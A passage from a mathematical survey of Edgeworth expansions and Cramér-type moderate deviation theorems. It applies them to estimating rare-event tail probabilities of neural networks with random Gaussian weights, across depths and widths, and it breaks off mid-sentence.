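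Stopping after g′(0) recovers the 1/n theorem, and keeping the next term lowers the total variation error to order 1/n². Nica and Ortmann prove this for any finite number of inputs and outputs, replacing the random variance with a random covariance matrix. The error bound depends on h only through its largest absolute value, so it holds for every event at once. The bound is additive for the same reason, since the largest value of h is 1 whether the event happens half the time or once in a billion draws.

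### Growth with depth

For ReLU networks without biases, the fourth cumulant has an exact formula at every depth. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so each extra layer multiplies V by a fresh independent average with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The average of V² therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 5/n per layer, and after l hidden layers

κ₄ = 3[(1 + 5/n)ˡ − 1].

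At width 256, this is 0.059 for one hidden layer, 0.64 for ten and 4.9 for fifty. When l is much smaller than n, the formula is close to 15l/n, so each layer adds about the same amount. A 1/n rate at fixed depth doesn't show this growth because its constant depends on the depth.

Nica and Ortmann simulated ReLU networks of width 100, with nearly 17 million samples at each depth. At layers 2, 4 and 8, the formula gives fourth cumulants of 0.31, 0.65 and 1.43. The gap between the simulated density and the Gaussian grew visibly with depth, and the corrected density matched the simulated density more closely than the Gaussian did.

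The correction also requires the ratio of depth to width, l/n, to be small, so a large width n is not enough if the network is too deep. When l/n is of order one, all terms of the expansion have similar size, and no finite number of cumulants describes the output adequately. If depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, the variance V stays random in the limit, with a log-normal distribution, and the output never becomes Gaussian.

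Nica and Ortmann derive a recursion that computes the fourth cumulants layer by layer for several inputs. The recursion averages over the weights, unlike the methods that propagate cumulants through one fixed network to estimate its behaviour on random inputs.

### Expansions of any order

Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, continues the expansion indefinitely. For every whole number m, there is an explicit combination of Hermite polynomials whose total variation distance from the network's output is at most a constant times 1/nᵐ. For one output and one input it takes the form

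φ(x) [1 + Σ E[Δᵏ] He₂ₖ(x)/(2ᵏ k!)],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to 2m − 1 and E[Δᵏ] is the average of Δᵏ. The case m = 1 contains only the average of Δ, which is zero here, so it is the plain Gaussian. The lower bound also has order 1/nᵐ when the expansion uses the network's own mean covariance, so each rate is the best possible for its expansion. The result extends to networks whose hidden-layer weights are not Gaussian, provided that their moments are finite, the activation function is Lipschitz, and the biases and last-layer weights are Gaussian.

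The following table takes the unknown constants to be 1 and gives the threshold at which the Gaussian tail equals the error:

| Error | Size at width 256 | Threshold | Size at width 10,000 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 |
| 1/n² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 | 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 |
| 1/n³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 | 10⁻¹² | 7.0 |
| 1/n⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.2 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.2 |

At width 256, an error of 1/n² gives about as much assurance as 200,000 clean samples, compared with 36 for the Berry–Esseen bound. If someone proved the 1/n⁴ bound with a constant near 1, it would give useful information about events with a probability of one in a billion, at least for random weights.

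The difficulty is the constants, which depend on the depth, the activation function, the inputs and the order m. For example, a bound of C/n⁴ with C = 10⁶ is no better at width 256 than one of 15/n². Adding more terms at a fixed width does not necessarily improve the approximation either. Celli notes that high-degree Hermite polynomials oscillate strongly, and that at small widths their contributions can dominate before the expansion converges. Edgeworth expansions in classical statistics have the same well-known weakness.

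Even with good constants, the threshold at a fixed order grows slowly with width. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to n^(−m) gives x = √(2m ln n), which slightly overstates the thresholds in the table. Doubling the threshold at the same width takes roughly four times the order. Beyond the threshold, the theorem still does not rule out a probability of zero.

### The correction in the tails

The corrected approximation can be much more accurate than its theorem guarantees. Integrating the corrected density above x gives the tail probability

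P(Z > x) + (κ₄/24)(x³ − 3x)φ(x).

For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network at width 256 and x = 6, the Gaussian tail probability is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹. The first correction raises it to 3.9 × 10⁻⁹, and including all terms of order 1/n² raises it to 6.9 × 10⁻⁹. A direct calculation from the random-variance formula gives about 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the estimate with only the first correction is too small by a factor of about two. However, an error bound of 1/n², with constant 1, guarantees only that the true value lies between zero and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

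The first correction becomes inaccurate further out, and at 10 standard deviations it is too small by a factor of about 5,000. It multiplies the Gaussian density by a polynomial, whereas the density for a draw with V = v above 1 is the standard normal density times e^((1 − 1/v)x²/2)/√v. This factor grows faster than any polynomial, so the correction is always too small far enough into the tail.

Nica and Ortmann also find the largest discrepancies in the tails. They simulated a linear network (one whose activation function leaves its input unchanged) of width 32 and compared the joint density of one layer-4 unit's outputs on two inputs with the corrected density. The two agreed closely in the bulk of the distribution, but in the tails the ratio of the corrected density to the Gaussian kept growing and the simulated ratio did not. The correction was therefore too large in the part of the tail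 they could sample, while in the ReLU calculation above it was too small much further out. Both can happen in the same network because the next terms of the expansion change sign as x increases.

The simulation had too few samples to test the far tail. It used about 4 million, and Nica and Ortmann marked any region with fewer than 100 samples as having too little data. A region therefore needed a probability of at least about 1 in 42,000 to have enough.

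### Negative probabilities

A truncated expansion integrates to 1, but it can be negative in places. Celli, like Nica and Ortmann, therefore describes the approximation as a signed measure, which can assign negative values to some events. A small negative value is consistent with the theorems because it can be within the additive error of a small positive probability.

The sign of the fourth cumulant determines how the corrected density behaves in the tails. For a standardised sum of 20 independent uniform variables, κ₄ = −0.06, and the corrected density is negative for every x above about 4.8 because the x⁴ term outweighs the 1. At x = 6, the formula gives a tail probability of −2.0 × 10⁻⁹. The true probability is tiny but positive, since the sum can reach about 7.7 standard deviations.

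This failure cannot occur with Gaussian weights, because κ₄ = 3Var(V) is never negative. But a large positive κ₄ makes the corrected density negative elsewhere. He₄ reaches its minimum of −6 at x = √3 ≈ 1.73, so the corrected density is negative there once κ₄ exceeds 4. By the exact formula, κ₄ first exceeds 4 at 44 hidden layers in a ReLU network of width 256.

Higher-order expansions can turn negative in the tails even with Gaussian weights. When m = 2, the last term in Celli's formula is the average of Δ³ times He₆(x)/48. The average of Δ³ is negative if V is skewed towards low values, which can happen with a saturating activation function such as tanh when most hidden units are close to their maximum size and a few are near zero. The term then dominates in the tails and makes the approximate density negative there, even though the true density is positive everywhere.

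## Cramér-type theorems for sums: bounding the ratio to the Gaussian tail

A Cramér-type moderate deviation theorem bounds the ratio P(W > x)/P(Z > x), so it stays informative about events much rarer than one in √n and can rule out a probability of zero. But it assumes that very large individual terms are exponentially rare, and it holds only for x up to a threshold that grows with n. For a sum of n independent terms, this threshold is of order n^(1/6), which is about 4.6 at n = 10,000. Correcting for skewness and higher cumulants extends the range almost to √n.

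### Cramér's theorem and series

Take the same standardised sum W = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n as in the Berry–Esseen theorem. Write E for an average and X for a single term, and assume that E e^(t|X|) is finite for some t > 0. The probability that |X| exceeds y then falls at least as fast as e^(−ty). Under this assumption there are positive constants a and A such that

|P(W > x)/P(Z > x) − 1| ≤ A(1 + x³)/√n for 0 ≤ x ≤ a·n^(1/6).

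The constants depend only on t and on a bound for E e^(t|X|). *From Stein identities to moderate deviations* (Chen, Fang and Shao, 2009) quotes the theorem in this form and notes that both the range and the order of the error are optimal. If x grows more slowly than n^(1/6), the right side tends to zero, so the relative error of the Gaussian tail vanishes even though the probability also tends to zero.

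Harald Cramér proved the first theorem of this kind in 1938. He worked on insurance, where the sum is a company's total claims and the rare event is an unusually large total. In the English translation, *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér, 2018), he points out that the additive bounds of the time showed the ratio tending to 1 only for x up to a multiple of √(log n), and he wanted to let x grow like a power of n.

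His main result goes well beyond n^(1/6). For any x > 1 that grows more slowly than √n, written x = o(√n), the modern version is

P(W > x)/P(Z > x) = exp[(x³/√n)·λ(x/√n)] · [1 + O((1 + x)/√n)],

where O(…) stands for an error of at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The function λ is a power series, λ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + …, now called the Cramér series. Its coefficients come from the cumulants of a single term:

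c₀ = κ₃/6 and c₁ = (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)/24.

The simpler theorem follows by dropping the exponential factor, which is close to 1 when x³/√n is small. Cramér's own version had an extra factor of log n in the error unless the terms had a partly continuous distribution. He used Lyapunov's additive bound, of order (log n)/√n, because the Berry–Esseen theorem wasn't proved until three years later.

### An example with an exact answer

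Let each term be an exponential random variable with mean 1, minus 1. The sum of n exponential variables has a gamma distribution, so we can compute the tail exactly and compare. The k-th cumulant of a term is (k − 1)!, which gives c₀ = 1/3 and c₁ = −1/4. Döring, Jansen and Schubert (2021), in *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation*, work out the whole series for this case. The exponent is

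x³/(3√n) − x⁴/(4n) + x⁵/(5n^(3/2)) − …

At n = 10,000 the results are:

| Threshold x | Gaussian tail | Exact tail | Exact ratio | Ratio from c₀ alone | Ratio from c₀ and c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.47 × 10⁻³ | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.89 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.49 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.99 | 2.05 | 1.99 |
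| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻²² | 22 | 28 | 22 |

The plain Gaussian tail is about 10% too low at 3 standard deviations and a third too low at 5. At 10 standard deviations it is too low by a factor of 22, but two terms of Cramér's series correct nearly all of that error. The first Edgeworth correction gives a ratio to the Gaussian tail of only 4.3 there, because it is a polynomial, whereas Cramér's correction is in an exponent.

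In the lower tail the skewness acts the other way. The probability that W falls below −5 is only 0.65 times the Gaussian value.

### The proof by reweighting

Cramér's proof changes the distribution so that it is centred at the threshold x, applies an additive bound there, where such bounds are informative, and converts the result back to the original distribution. The steps below follow Döring and colleagues and use coin flips (terms equal to +1 or −1) with n = 10,000 and x = 6 as a running example.

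**Reweighting** multiplies the probability of each value y of a single term by e^(hy) and divides it by M(h) = E e^(hX), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With h > 0, large values become more likely. This step needs exponential moments, because without them M(h) is infinite. The terms remain independent.

We choose h so that K′(h) = x/√n, where K(h) = ln M(h). Since K′(h) is the mean of a reweighted term, W has mean exactly x under the reweighting, and W > x has a probability of roughly one half. For the coin flips, h is about 0.06, and each reweighted coin comes up +1 with probability 0.53.

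Let U be the reweighted sum, shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds its Kolmogorov distance from a Gaussian by some d of order 1/√n. Reweighting hardly changes the shape of the coin flips' distribution, so d is still 0.0047.

**Convert back.** Undoing the weights gives the exact identity

P(W > x) = e^(−nI) · E[e^(−yU); U > 0],

where the average counts only outcomes with U > 0. Here I = hK′(h) − K(h), and y is h√n times the standard deviation of a reweighted term, which is close to x. If we replace U by a standard normal Z, the average becomes

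B(y) = e^(y²/2) · P(Z > y).

The function e^(−yu) falls steadily from 1 to 0 for u > 0, so the replacement changes the average by at most 2d.

The true probability is therefore e^(−nI) times a number within 2d of B(y). The tiny factor e^(−nI) multiplies both the main term and the error, so it cancels in their ratio and leaves a relative error of at most 2d/B(y). For large y, B(y) is about 1/(y√(2π)), which shrinks much more slowly than the Gaussian tail. An additive error of order 1/√n at the new centre therefore becomes a relative error of order (1 + x)/√n in the original tail. The Cramér series comes from the exponent, since nI = x²/2 − (x³/√n)·λ(x/√n).

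For the coin flips, e^(−nI) is 1.51 × 10⁻⁸, B(y) is 0.0648 and 2d is 0.0094. The probability of exceeding 6 standard deviations is therefore within 15% of 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or between 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.12 × 10⁻⁹. Without the reweighting, the same theorem only places the probability between zero and 0.0047. About 21,000 coin flips would reduce the relative error to 10%, whereas the unweighted theorem requires 2.2 × 10¹⁷ terms just to show that a probability is at most one in a billion.

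The improvement comes from information that the Kolmogorov distance does not contain. The proof uses M(h), which depends on the whole distribution of a term, including its far tail, and uses independence to multiply n copies of M(h).

### How rare an event the theorem reaches

At the edge of the range, x = n^(1/6), the exponential part of the Gaussian tail is e^(−x²/2) = exp(−n^(1/3)/2). This gives a quick estimate of the rarest event the uncorrected theorem covers:

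| Width n | n^(1/6) | exp(−n^(1/3)/2) | Gaussian tail at n^(1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.5 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 170 |
| 4,096 | 4.0 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 580,000 |

Bounding the ratio to the Gaussian tail at x standard deviations takes a sum of about x⁶ terms. At x = 6, where the Gaussian tail probability is about one in a billion, that is 46,656 terms.

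These figures are optimistic. At the edge of the range, (1 + x³)/√n is slightly above 1, so the theorem bounds the relative error only by a constant that need not be small. In the exponential example, the true ratio at the edge is about 1.4. Bringing the uncorrected ratio down to 1.1 at 6 standard deviations would take more than half a million exponential terms.

The table also sets the constants a and A to 1, but the proved constants are much worse. Döring and colleagues give a version of the series theorem with explicit constants. For the exponential example at n = 10,000 and x = 3, it bounds the relative error by about 1,500, while the actual error after the series correction is about 0.0025. At 6 standard deviations, the bound falls to 0.1 only when the sum has about 160 million terms. They say they know of no application of their explicit formula, since its purpose is to show that the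 constant stays bounded.

The weakness comes more from the general-purpose estimates than from the method. Reweighting an exponential variable gives another exponential variable, so we can carry out the proof for this example by hand, as with the coin flips. With the same 10,000 terms, the proof then guarantees a relative error of at most 19% at x = 3. Someone who knows the exact distribution of the terms can therefore get a usable bound from the argument, even where the published theorem gives none.

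### Why the range must end

The uncorrected theorem cannot hold at all thresholds. A sum of n random signs, divided by √n, cannot exceed √n, which is 16 at n = 256. Beyond that point the true probability is zero but the Gaussian tail is still positive, so the relative error is −100%. Cramér made the same observation for bounded terms in general and gave it as a reason to restrict x to o(√n).

The sum's tail falls below the Gaussian tail well before the sum reaches its maximum. Random signs have no skewness, so c₀ = 0, but their fourth cumulant is −2, so the ratio of the two tails is close to exp(−x⁴/(12n)). At n = 10,000, this formula gives 0.92 at 10 standard deviations and 0.26 at 20.

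When the terms are skewed, the ratio departs from 1 at smaller thresholds, of order n^(1/6). The leading factor exp(κ₃x³/(6√n)) has nearly the same effect as moving the threshold from x to x − κ₃x²/(6√n). In the exponential example, this moves a threshold of 6 to about 5.88, which doubles the probability. If x grows faster than n^(1/6), then by Cramér's theorem the ratio tends to infinity when the skewness is positive and to zero when it is negative.

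For heavy-tailed terms, the Gaussian approximation to the tail fails for a different reason. Normally, W exceeds x because many terms are each slightly larger than usual, which has probability about e^(−x²/2). But a single term can also push W past x by exceeding x√n. If P(|X| > y) is about e^(−y^α) for some α below 1, this has probability about e^(−(x√n)^α). The two exponents are of equal size when x is of order n^(α/(4−2α)), and above that threshold one large term is the more likely cause. Döring and colleagues use this comparison to show that a better proof could not remove the limit on the range of x in the heavy-tailed theorems.

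For α = 1/2 the crossover is at n^(1/6), the same order at which skewness becomes important. So the basic theorem still holds for somewhat heavier tails than Cramér assumed. Chen and colleagues prove it when E e^(t√|X|) is finite, even if the terms have different distributions. Shao, Zhang and Zhang (2018), in *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation Theorems for Nonnormal Approximation*, note that this condition is also necessary. With α = 1/4 the crossover falls to n^(1/14), about 1.9 at n = 10,000.

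### Dependent terms and Stein's method

Reweighting is straightforward for independent terms because the average of e^(hS), where S is the sum of the terms, is a product of n equal factors. Dependent terms have no such product formula. Döring and colleagues describe how to avoid this problem by bounding every cumulant of W directly. If the j-th cumulant is at most (j − 2)!/Δ^(j−2) in size for every j ≥ 3, the series theorem holds with Δ in place of √n, up to a threshold proportional to Δ. W need not be a sum, but bounding infinitely many cumulants can be very hard.

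Stein's method needs less. It starts from the fact that a standard normal Z satisfies E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)] for every well-behaved function f, and that no other distribution does. For the variable of interest, one looks for an approximate version:

E[W f(W)] = E ∫ f′(W + t) dμ(t) + E[R f(W)].

Here μ is a random positive measure on the interval from −δ to δ, and R is a random remainder. If μ were always a unit mass at 0 and R were always 0, W would be exactly Gaussian.

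Chen and colleagues turn this identity into a relative-error theorem. Let D be the total mass of μ. Given W, the average of D must differ from 1 by at most δ₁(1 + |W|) and stay below some θ ≥ 1, and the average of R must be at most δ₂(1 + |W|) in size. Then

P(W > x)/P(Z > x) = 1 + O(θ³(1 + x³)(δ + δ₁ + δ₂))

for x up to 1/θ times the smallest of δ^(−1/3), δ₁^(−1/3) and δ₂^(−1/3). When all three errors are of order 1/√n, this is the classical result with its n^(1/6) range.

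The identity also bounds the exponential moments without independence, when the product formula is unavailable. With f(w) = e^(sw), the left side is the derivative of m(s) = E e^(sW), and the right side is close to s·m(s). Solving this approximate differential equation gives m(s) ≤ e^(s²/2 + small terms).

Their examples include sums built from a random permutation and the number of ones among the binary digits of a random integer. They also treat the Curie–Weiss model, a simple model of a magnet in which every spin influences every other. Away from the critical temperature, its total magnetization satisfies the usual theorem for x up to n^(1/6), so the theorem can hold even when all the terms depend on one another, if the dependence has enough structure. At the critical temperature, the limit has a non-Gaussian density proportional to e^(−y⁴/12). Shao and colleagues bound the ratio to that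 limit's tail, with an error of order (1 + x⁶)/√n for x up to n^(1/12).

The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires the jumps t to be bounded by δ, which in practice means bounded terms. Zhang removes this restriction for exchangeable pairs, which are pairs (W, W′) whose joint distribution stays the same when W and W′ are swapped. One typically constructs W′ by redrawing one of the random variables that determine W. Zhang applies this result to the number of triangles in a random graph on N vertices, where each possible edge is present independently with a fixed probability. The relative error is of order (1 + x³)/N for x up to N^(1/3). This is again the n^(1/6) range, where n is the number of possible edges, about N²/2.

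*Cramér-type moderate deviations under local dependence* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) treats sums in which each term depends only on a neighbourhood of other terms. The sum over each neighbourhood must have exponential moments, but the terms need not be bounded. Let κ be the largest number of neighbourhoods that any one neighbourhood overlaps. When the terms have typical size 1/√n, the relative error is of order κ²(1 + x³)/√n for x up to order n^(1/6)/κ^(1/3).

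The factor κ² weakens the bound considerably. In a sequence where terms more than m places apart are independent, κ = 8m + 1. With m = 10 and n = 10,000, κ²/√n is already about 66, so the bound is useless unless its constant is tiny. In a fixed network, where all hidden units share one input, κ would be n.

### From Wasserstein distances to relative error

An ordinary Wasserstein bound controls only the additive error in tail probabilities. In *From p-Wasserstein Bounds to Moderate Deviations*, Fang and Koike (2022) show that a family of p-Wasserstein bounds, taken over a range of p, can also control the relative error. The p-Wasserstein distance Wₚ is the smallest value of (E|W − Z|ᵖ)^(1/p) over all the ways W and Z can depend on each other. The ordinary distance is the case p = 1, and a larger p gives more weight to rare large gaps between W and Z.

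In its most useful case, their theorem assumes that for some A, Δ and p₀,

Wₚ ≤ A·p·Δ for all p from 1 to p₀,

where p₀ is at least 2|ln Δ|. Then, for a constant C that depends only on A,

|P(W > x)/P(Z > x) − 1| ≤ C(1 + x)(1 + |ln Δ| + x²)Δ

for x up to the smaller of √p₀ and Δ^(−1/3). With Δ = 1/√n and p₀ = n^(1/3), the range is n^(1/6). If the distance grows like p^α instead of p, the range shrinks to Δ^(−1/(2α+1)).

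The proof is short. Pair W with Z so that the p-th moment of their gap is as small as possible, and let ε = e·A·p·Δ. Markov's inequality gives

P(|W − Z| > ε) ≤ (ApΔ/ε)ᵖ = e^(−p).

Now choose p = ln(1/Δ) + x²/2, so that e^(−p) = Δ·e^(−x²/2). The chance of a gap larger than ε is then much smaller than the Gaussian tail itself. Apart from that chance, W can exceed x only if Z exceeds x − ε, so

P(W > x) ≤ P(Z > x − ε) + Δ·e^(−x²/2).

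A matching lower bound uses x + ε. When xε is small, moving the threshold by ε changes the Gaussian tail by a relative amount of about (1 + x)ε, and this change is the main error in the theorem.

For Δ = 0.001 (a million terms), A = 1 and x = 6, the argument uses p ≈ 25 and ε ≈ 0.068, and shows that P(W > 6) is between 0.64 and 1.53 times the Gaussian tail. If we knew only that the ordinary Wasserstein distance was at most 0.001, P(W > 6) could be about 5 × 10⁻⁴, more than 500,000 times the Gaussian tail. The difference comes entirely from controlling higher moments of the gap, up to order about x²/2 plus a logarithm.

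For independent terms, Fang and Koike verify the assumption using exponential moments. Let b be the smallest number for which E e^(|X|/b) ≤ 2 for every term. Their relative-error bound then has Δ = b²/√n, applies only when Δ is below a fixed constant, and covers x up to (n/b⁴)^(1/6). The bound has an extra log n compared with the classical theorem, which they think their approach cannot avoid.

Such theorems exclude the earlier sum of coin flips in which a term very rarely equals 700, because its parameter b is too large. It is about 36, compared with 1.4 for ordinary coin flips. At n = 10,000, b²/√n is about 13 and the range formula gives 0.43 standard deviations, so the theorem does not cover the threshold of 6, where the Gaussian approximation fails for that sum. The sum would need far more terms before the rare value stopped mattering.

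The method also covers dependent terms and random vectors if one can prove the p-Wasserstein bounds. Fang and Koike prove them for random permutations, certain polynomials in independent variables, and local dependence.

### Corrections for dependent terms

Most of the results so far for dependent terms compare W with the plain Gaussian tail, so skewness limits their range to n^(1/6). *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* (Liu, Liu and Lu, October 2026) combines the two main tools of this section. It reweights the distribution as Cramér did, then uses Stein's method instead of independence to show that the reweighted variable is close to Gaussian.

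Their general theorem keeps cumulants of W up to any fixed order m ≥ 3. For bounded independent terms, it reaches thresholds of order n^((m−1)/(2m+2)) with a relative error of order

(1 + x)/√n + x^(m+1)/n^((m−1)/2).

Correcting for skewness alone (m = 3) raises the threshold to n^(1/4), and adding the fourth cumulant (m = 4) raises it to n^(3/10). Including higher cumulants brings the exponent closer to the 1/2 in Cramér's √n. Ignoring constants, the thresholds at n = 256 are 2.5 without a correction, 4.0 with skewness, and 5.3 with the fourth cumulant added. At n = 10,000 they are 4.6, 10 and 16.

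The main application is to bounded terms with local dependence, where the corrected ratio is

exp[Γ₃x³/6 + (Γ₄ − 3Γ₃²)x⁴/24],

with Γ₃ and Γ₄ the third and fourth cumulants of W itself. These are the first two terms of the Cramér series, now without independence. The previous best result of this type, by Fang, Luo and Shao in 2020, stopped at n^(1/4) and applied only to functions of small groups of independent variables. Liu and colleagues also obtain a fourth-order correction for the Curie–Weiss model and a third-order one for random permutations.

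At realistic sizes, dependence can cancel most of this gain. The range is of order n^(3/10)/κ^(6/5), where κ is now the size of the largest neighbourhood that four linked terms can have. Even in a sequence where only adjacent terms depend on each other, κ is 6, which reduces the nominal threshold from 16 to 1.8 at n = 10,000. At a million terms, the reduced threshold is 7.3. The theorem also still requires bounded jumps in the Stein identity. Extending it to unbounded jumps needs further assumptions, and Liu and colleagues leave this to future work.

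## How far the Gaussian tail holds for networks with random weights

For a network of width n with random Gaussian weights and one fixed input, the Gaussian tail has a small relative error only while the threshold x is small compared with n^(1/4). The general theorem for sums requires x to be small compared with n^(1/6). The range is longer here because the output's distribution is symmetric, so it has no skewness. Even at width 256, with one hidden ReLU layer, the true tail probability is 14% above the Gaussian value at 3 standard deviations and about eight times that value at 6. Extra layers make the gap much larger.

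### One hidden layer

Recall that with Gaussian weights W = √V · Z, where V is a random variance with mean 1. The tail probability is therefore an average of Gaussian tails:

P(W > x) = E[P(Z > x/√V)].

The steps below are a calculation, not a published theorem about networks. Write V = 1 + Δ. Since P(Z > x) behaves roughly like e^(−x²/2), a draw with fluctuation Δ has a tail probability of about

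exp(−x²/(2V)) ≈ exp(−x²/2) · exp(x²Δ/2).

The ratio to the Gaussian tail is then the average of exp(x²Δ/2). For one hidden ReLU layer, Δ is nearly Gaussian with variance 5/n. The average of e^(cΔ) for a Gaussian Δ is e^(c²·Var(Δ)/2), and putting in c = x²/2 gives

P(W > x)/P(Z > x) ≈ exp(5x⁴/(8n)).

The exponent is small as long as x is small compared with n^(1/4). Beyond that, the ratio grows very quickly.

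Cramér's series gives the same answer. It applies because each term of the sum is a Gaussian output weight times the ReLU of another Gaussian, and such a product has exponential moments. The output weights are symmetric about zero, so κ₃ = 0 and the series starts with c₁ = κ₄/24 = 15/24 = 5/8. For one hidden layer, the n^(1/4) range therefore follows from Cramér's 1938 theorem. Liu and colleagues reach the same power of n for dependent terms by correcting for skewness, which is already zero here.

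The symmetry of the Gaussian output weights keeps the network's tail closer to Gaussian. At width 10,000 and 3 standard deviations, the upper tail is 0.4% above the Gaussian value. It would be about 20% above if the output weights were instead exponential variables minus 1, which have the same mean and variance but are skewed.

### Numbers at width 256 and width 10,000

For one hidden ReLU layer of width 256, the next table compares the fourth-cumulant correction from the Edgeworth expansion, the exponential formula, and the average over V, computed numerically. The columns after the second give ratios to the Gaussian tail.

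| Threshold x | Gaussian tail | Numerical ratio | With fourth-cumulant correction | exp(5x⁴/(8n)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.95 | 2.39 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.0 | 24 |

At 5 standard deviations the correction is already larger than the Gaussian tail itself, so there is no reason to trust it, and it is in fact too small. The exponential formula gives too large a value because it leaves the term −(53/24)x⁶/n² out of the exponent. At x = 6, that term would cancel half of the leading term.

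The Gaussian tail is too low in every row, so anyone who uses it to rule out a harmful output would underestimate the risk. The true tail is higher because V is sometimes large. When the output exceeds 6, V is typically about 1.27, nearly two standard deviations above its mean, so Z only has to exceed about 5.3.

The Gaussian tail is much more accurate at width 10,000, where the true probability is about 8% higher than the Gaussian value at 6 standard deviations and 81% higher at 10. It is accurate to within 10% up to about 2.8 standard deviations at width 256 and 6.4 at width 10,000. A network needs about 8,000 hidden units for the Gaussian tail to be within 10% at 6 standard deviations, while the skewed sum of exponential variables needed more than half a million terms for the same accuracy.

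### Deeper networks

After l hidden ReLU layers without biases, the variance of V is about 5l/n when l is much smaller than n. The leading exponent becomes 5lx⁴/(8n), and the range of x over which the Gaussian tail holds shrinks to order (n/l)^(1/4). A network with twice as many layers needs twice the width to keep the same relative error at a given x.

For a network with four hidden layers of width 256, the fourth-cumulant correction raises the tail probability 59% above the Gaussian value at 3 standard deviations. At 4, the correction alone is more than twice the Gaussian value. Averaging numerically over V gives a tail probability 1.55 times the Gaussian value at 3 standard deviations, 4.0 times at 4, 20 times at 5 and 230 times at 6. An output beyond 6 standard deviations has a Gaussian probability of about one in a billion, but it occurs about once in 4.4 million draws. In those draws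 V is near 1.9, so Z only has to exceed about 4.3 for the output to pass 6 standard deviations.

With fifty layers at the same width, the Gaussian tail is useless for estimating the probability of rare events. The logarithm of V is then roughly Gaussian with variance close to 1, and the output exceeds 6 standard deviations about once in 3,200 draws.

How fast the error builds up depends on the activation function. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, studies a class of smooth activation functions, including tanh, with the weight variance tuned so that signals neither explode nor die out quickly with depth. For deep networks of this class, the standardised fourth cumulant is about 2l/n to leading order, compared with 15l/n for ReLU. The same calculation gives a leading exponent of lx⁴/(12n), 7.5 times smaller than for ReLU. This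 extends the range by a factor of about 1.65 but doesn't change the power of n.

### The far tail at a fixed width

No relative-error bound can hold at every threshold while the width stays fixed. If V exceeds 1 + ε with some positive probability q, then

P(W > x) ≥ q · P(Z > x/√(1 + ε)),

and the right side divided by P(Z > x) tends to infinity as x grows. The argument works for every activation function for which V is random. With a bounded function such as tanh, V is bounded too, so the tail is never heavier than that of a Gaussian with some larger variance.

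ReLU tails are heavier than those of any Gaussian. For one hidden layer,

E e^(sW) = [½ + ½(1 − 2s²/n)^(−1/2)]ⁿ,

which becomes infinite when s reaches √(n/2). Far enough out, the tail therefore falls only like e^(−x√(n/2)), apart from slower factors. At width 256, each further standard deviation eventually divides the probability by about 82,000, whereas for a Gaussian the divisor keeps growing. This behaviour sets in when x is comparable to √n.

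More layers make the far tail even heavier. With l hidden layers, a very large output can come from a single path through the network, whose l + 1 Gaussian weights multiply together. The most likely way for the product to reach y is for each weight to have size about y^(1/(l+1)), which has a probability of roughly exp(−c·y^(2/(l+1))) for some constant c.

*Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves a bound of this kind for ReLU-like activation functions. The values entering layer ℓ have tails no heavier than exp(−c·x^(2/ℓ)), and the exponent 2/ℓ is the best possible. The first layer is exactly Gaussian, the second has exponential tails, and later layers have heavier ones. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) extends this description to other weight distributions, and for Gaussian weights gives exponents of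 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 in the first four layers. It illustrates this with samples from networks that have only four units per layer, where the far tail starts early enough to see.

*Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) reports a similar experiment with 100 ReLU layers, in which the tails grew heavier with depth. The layers also narrowed from 1,000 units to 10, and V fluctuates more in narrow layers, so depth was not the only cause.

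### Cumulant bounds and the missing constants

Cramér's theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks because their outputs are not sums of independent terms. The cumulant method that Döring and colleagues describe seems a natural replacement, but it needs an explicit bound on every cumulant of W.

Hanin's main theorem proves half of this. For a fixed depth and any activation function satisfying mild conditions, every odd cumulant of the output is zero and, for even k, the k-th cumulant is of order n^(1−k/2), the same power of n as for a sum of independent terms. But the theorem has an unspecified constant for each k, and these constants could grow arbitrarily fast with k.

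Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi (2024) point out this gap in *Large and moderate deviations for Gaussian neural networks*. They note that the cumulant method might give moderate deviation estimates for networks, but that Hanin's bounds do not seem useful for this without the constants, and they leave the question to future research. They use a different method to prove results about the exponent of the probability.

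The constants must not grow much faster than k!. *Separating Time-Varying Network Composition from Predictive Dependence under Noisy Network Measurement* (2026), a statistics paper about other kinds of networks, shows how to check this for a weighted sum of independent terms with exponential tails. If the squared weights add up to 1 and the largest weight is κ, the j-th cumulant is at most j!·Cʲ·κ^(j−2). With equal weights, this bound again gives the n^(1/6) range.

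A later result by Nica and Ortmann fills part of the gap. They prove an exact formula at every width, which for one output and one input reads

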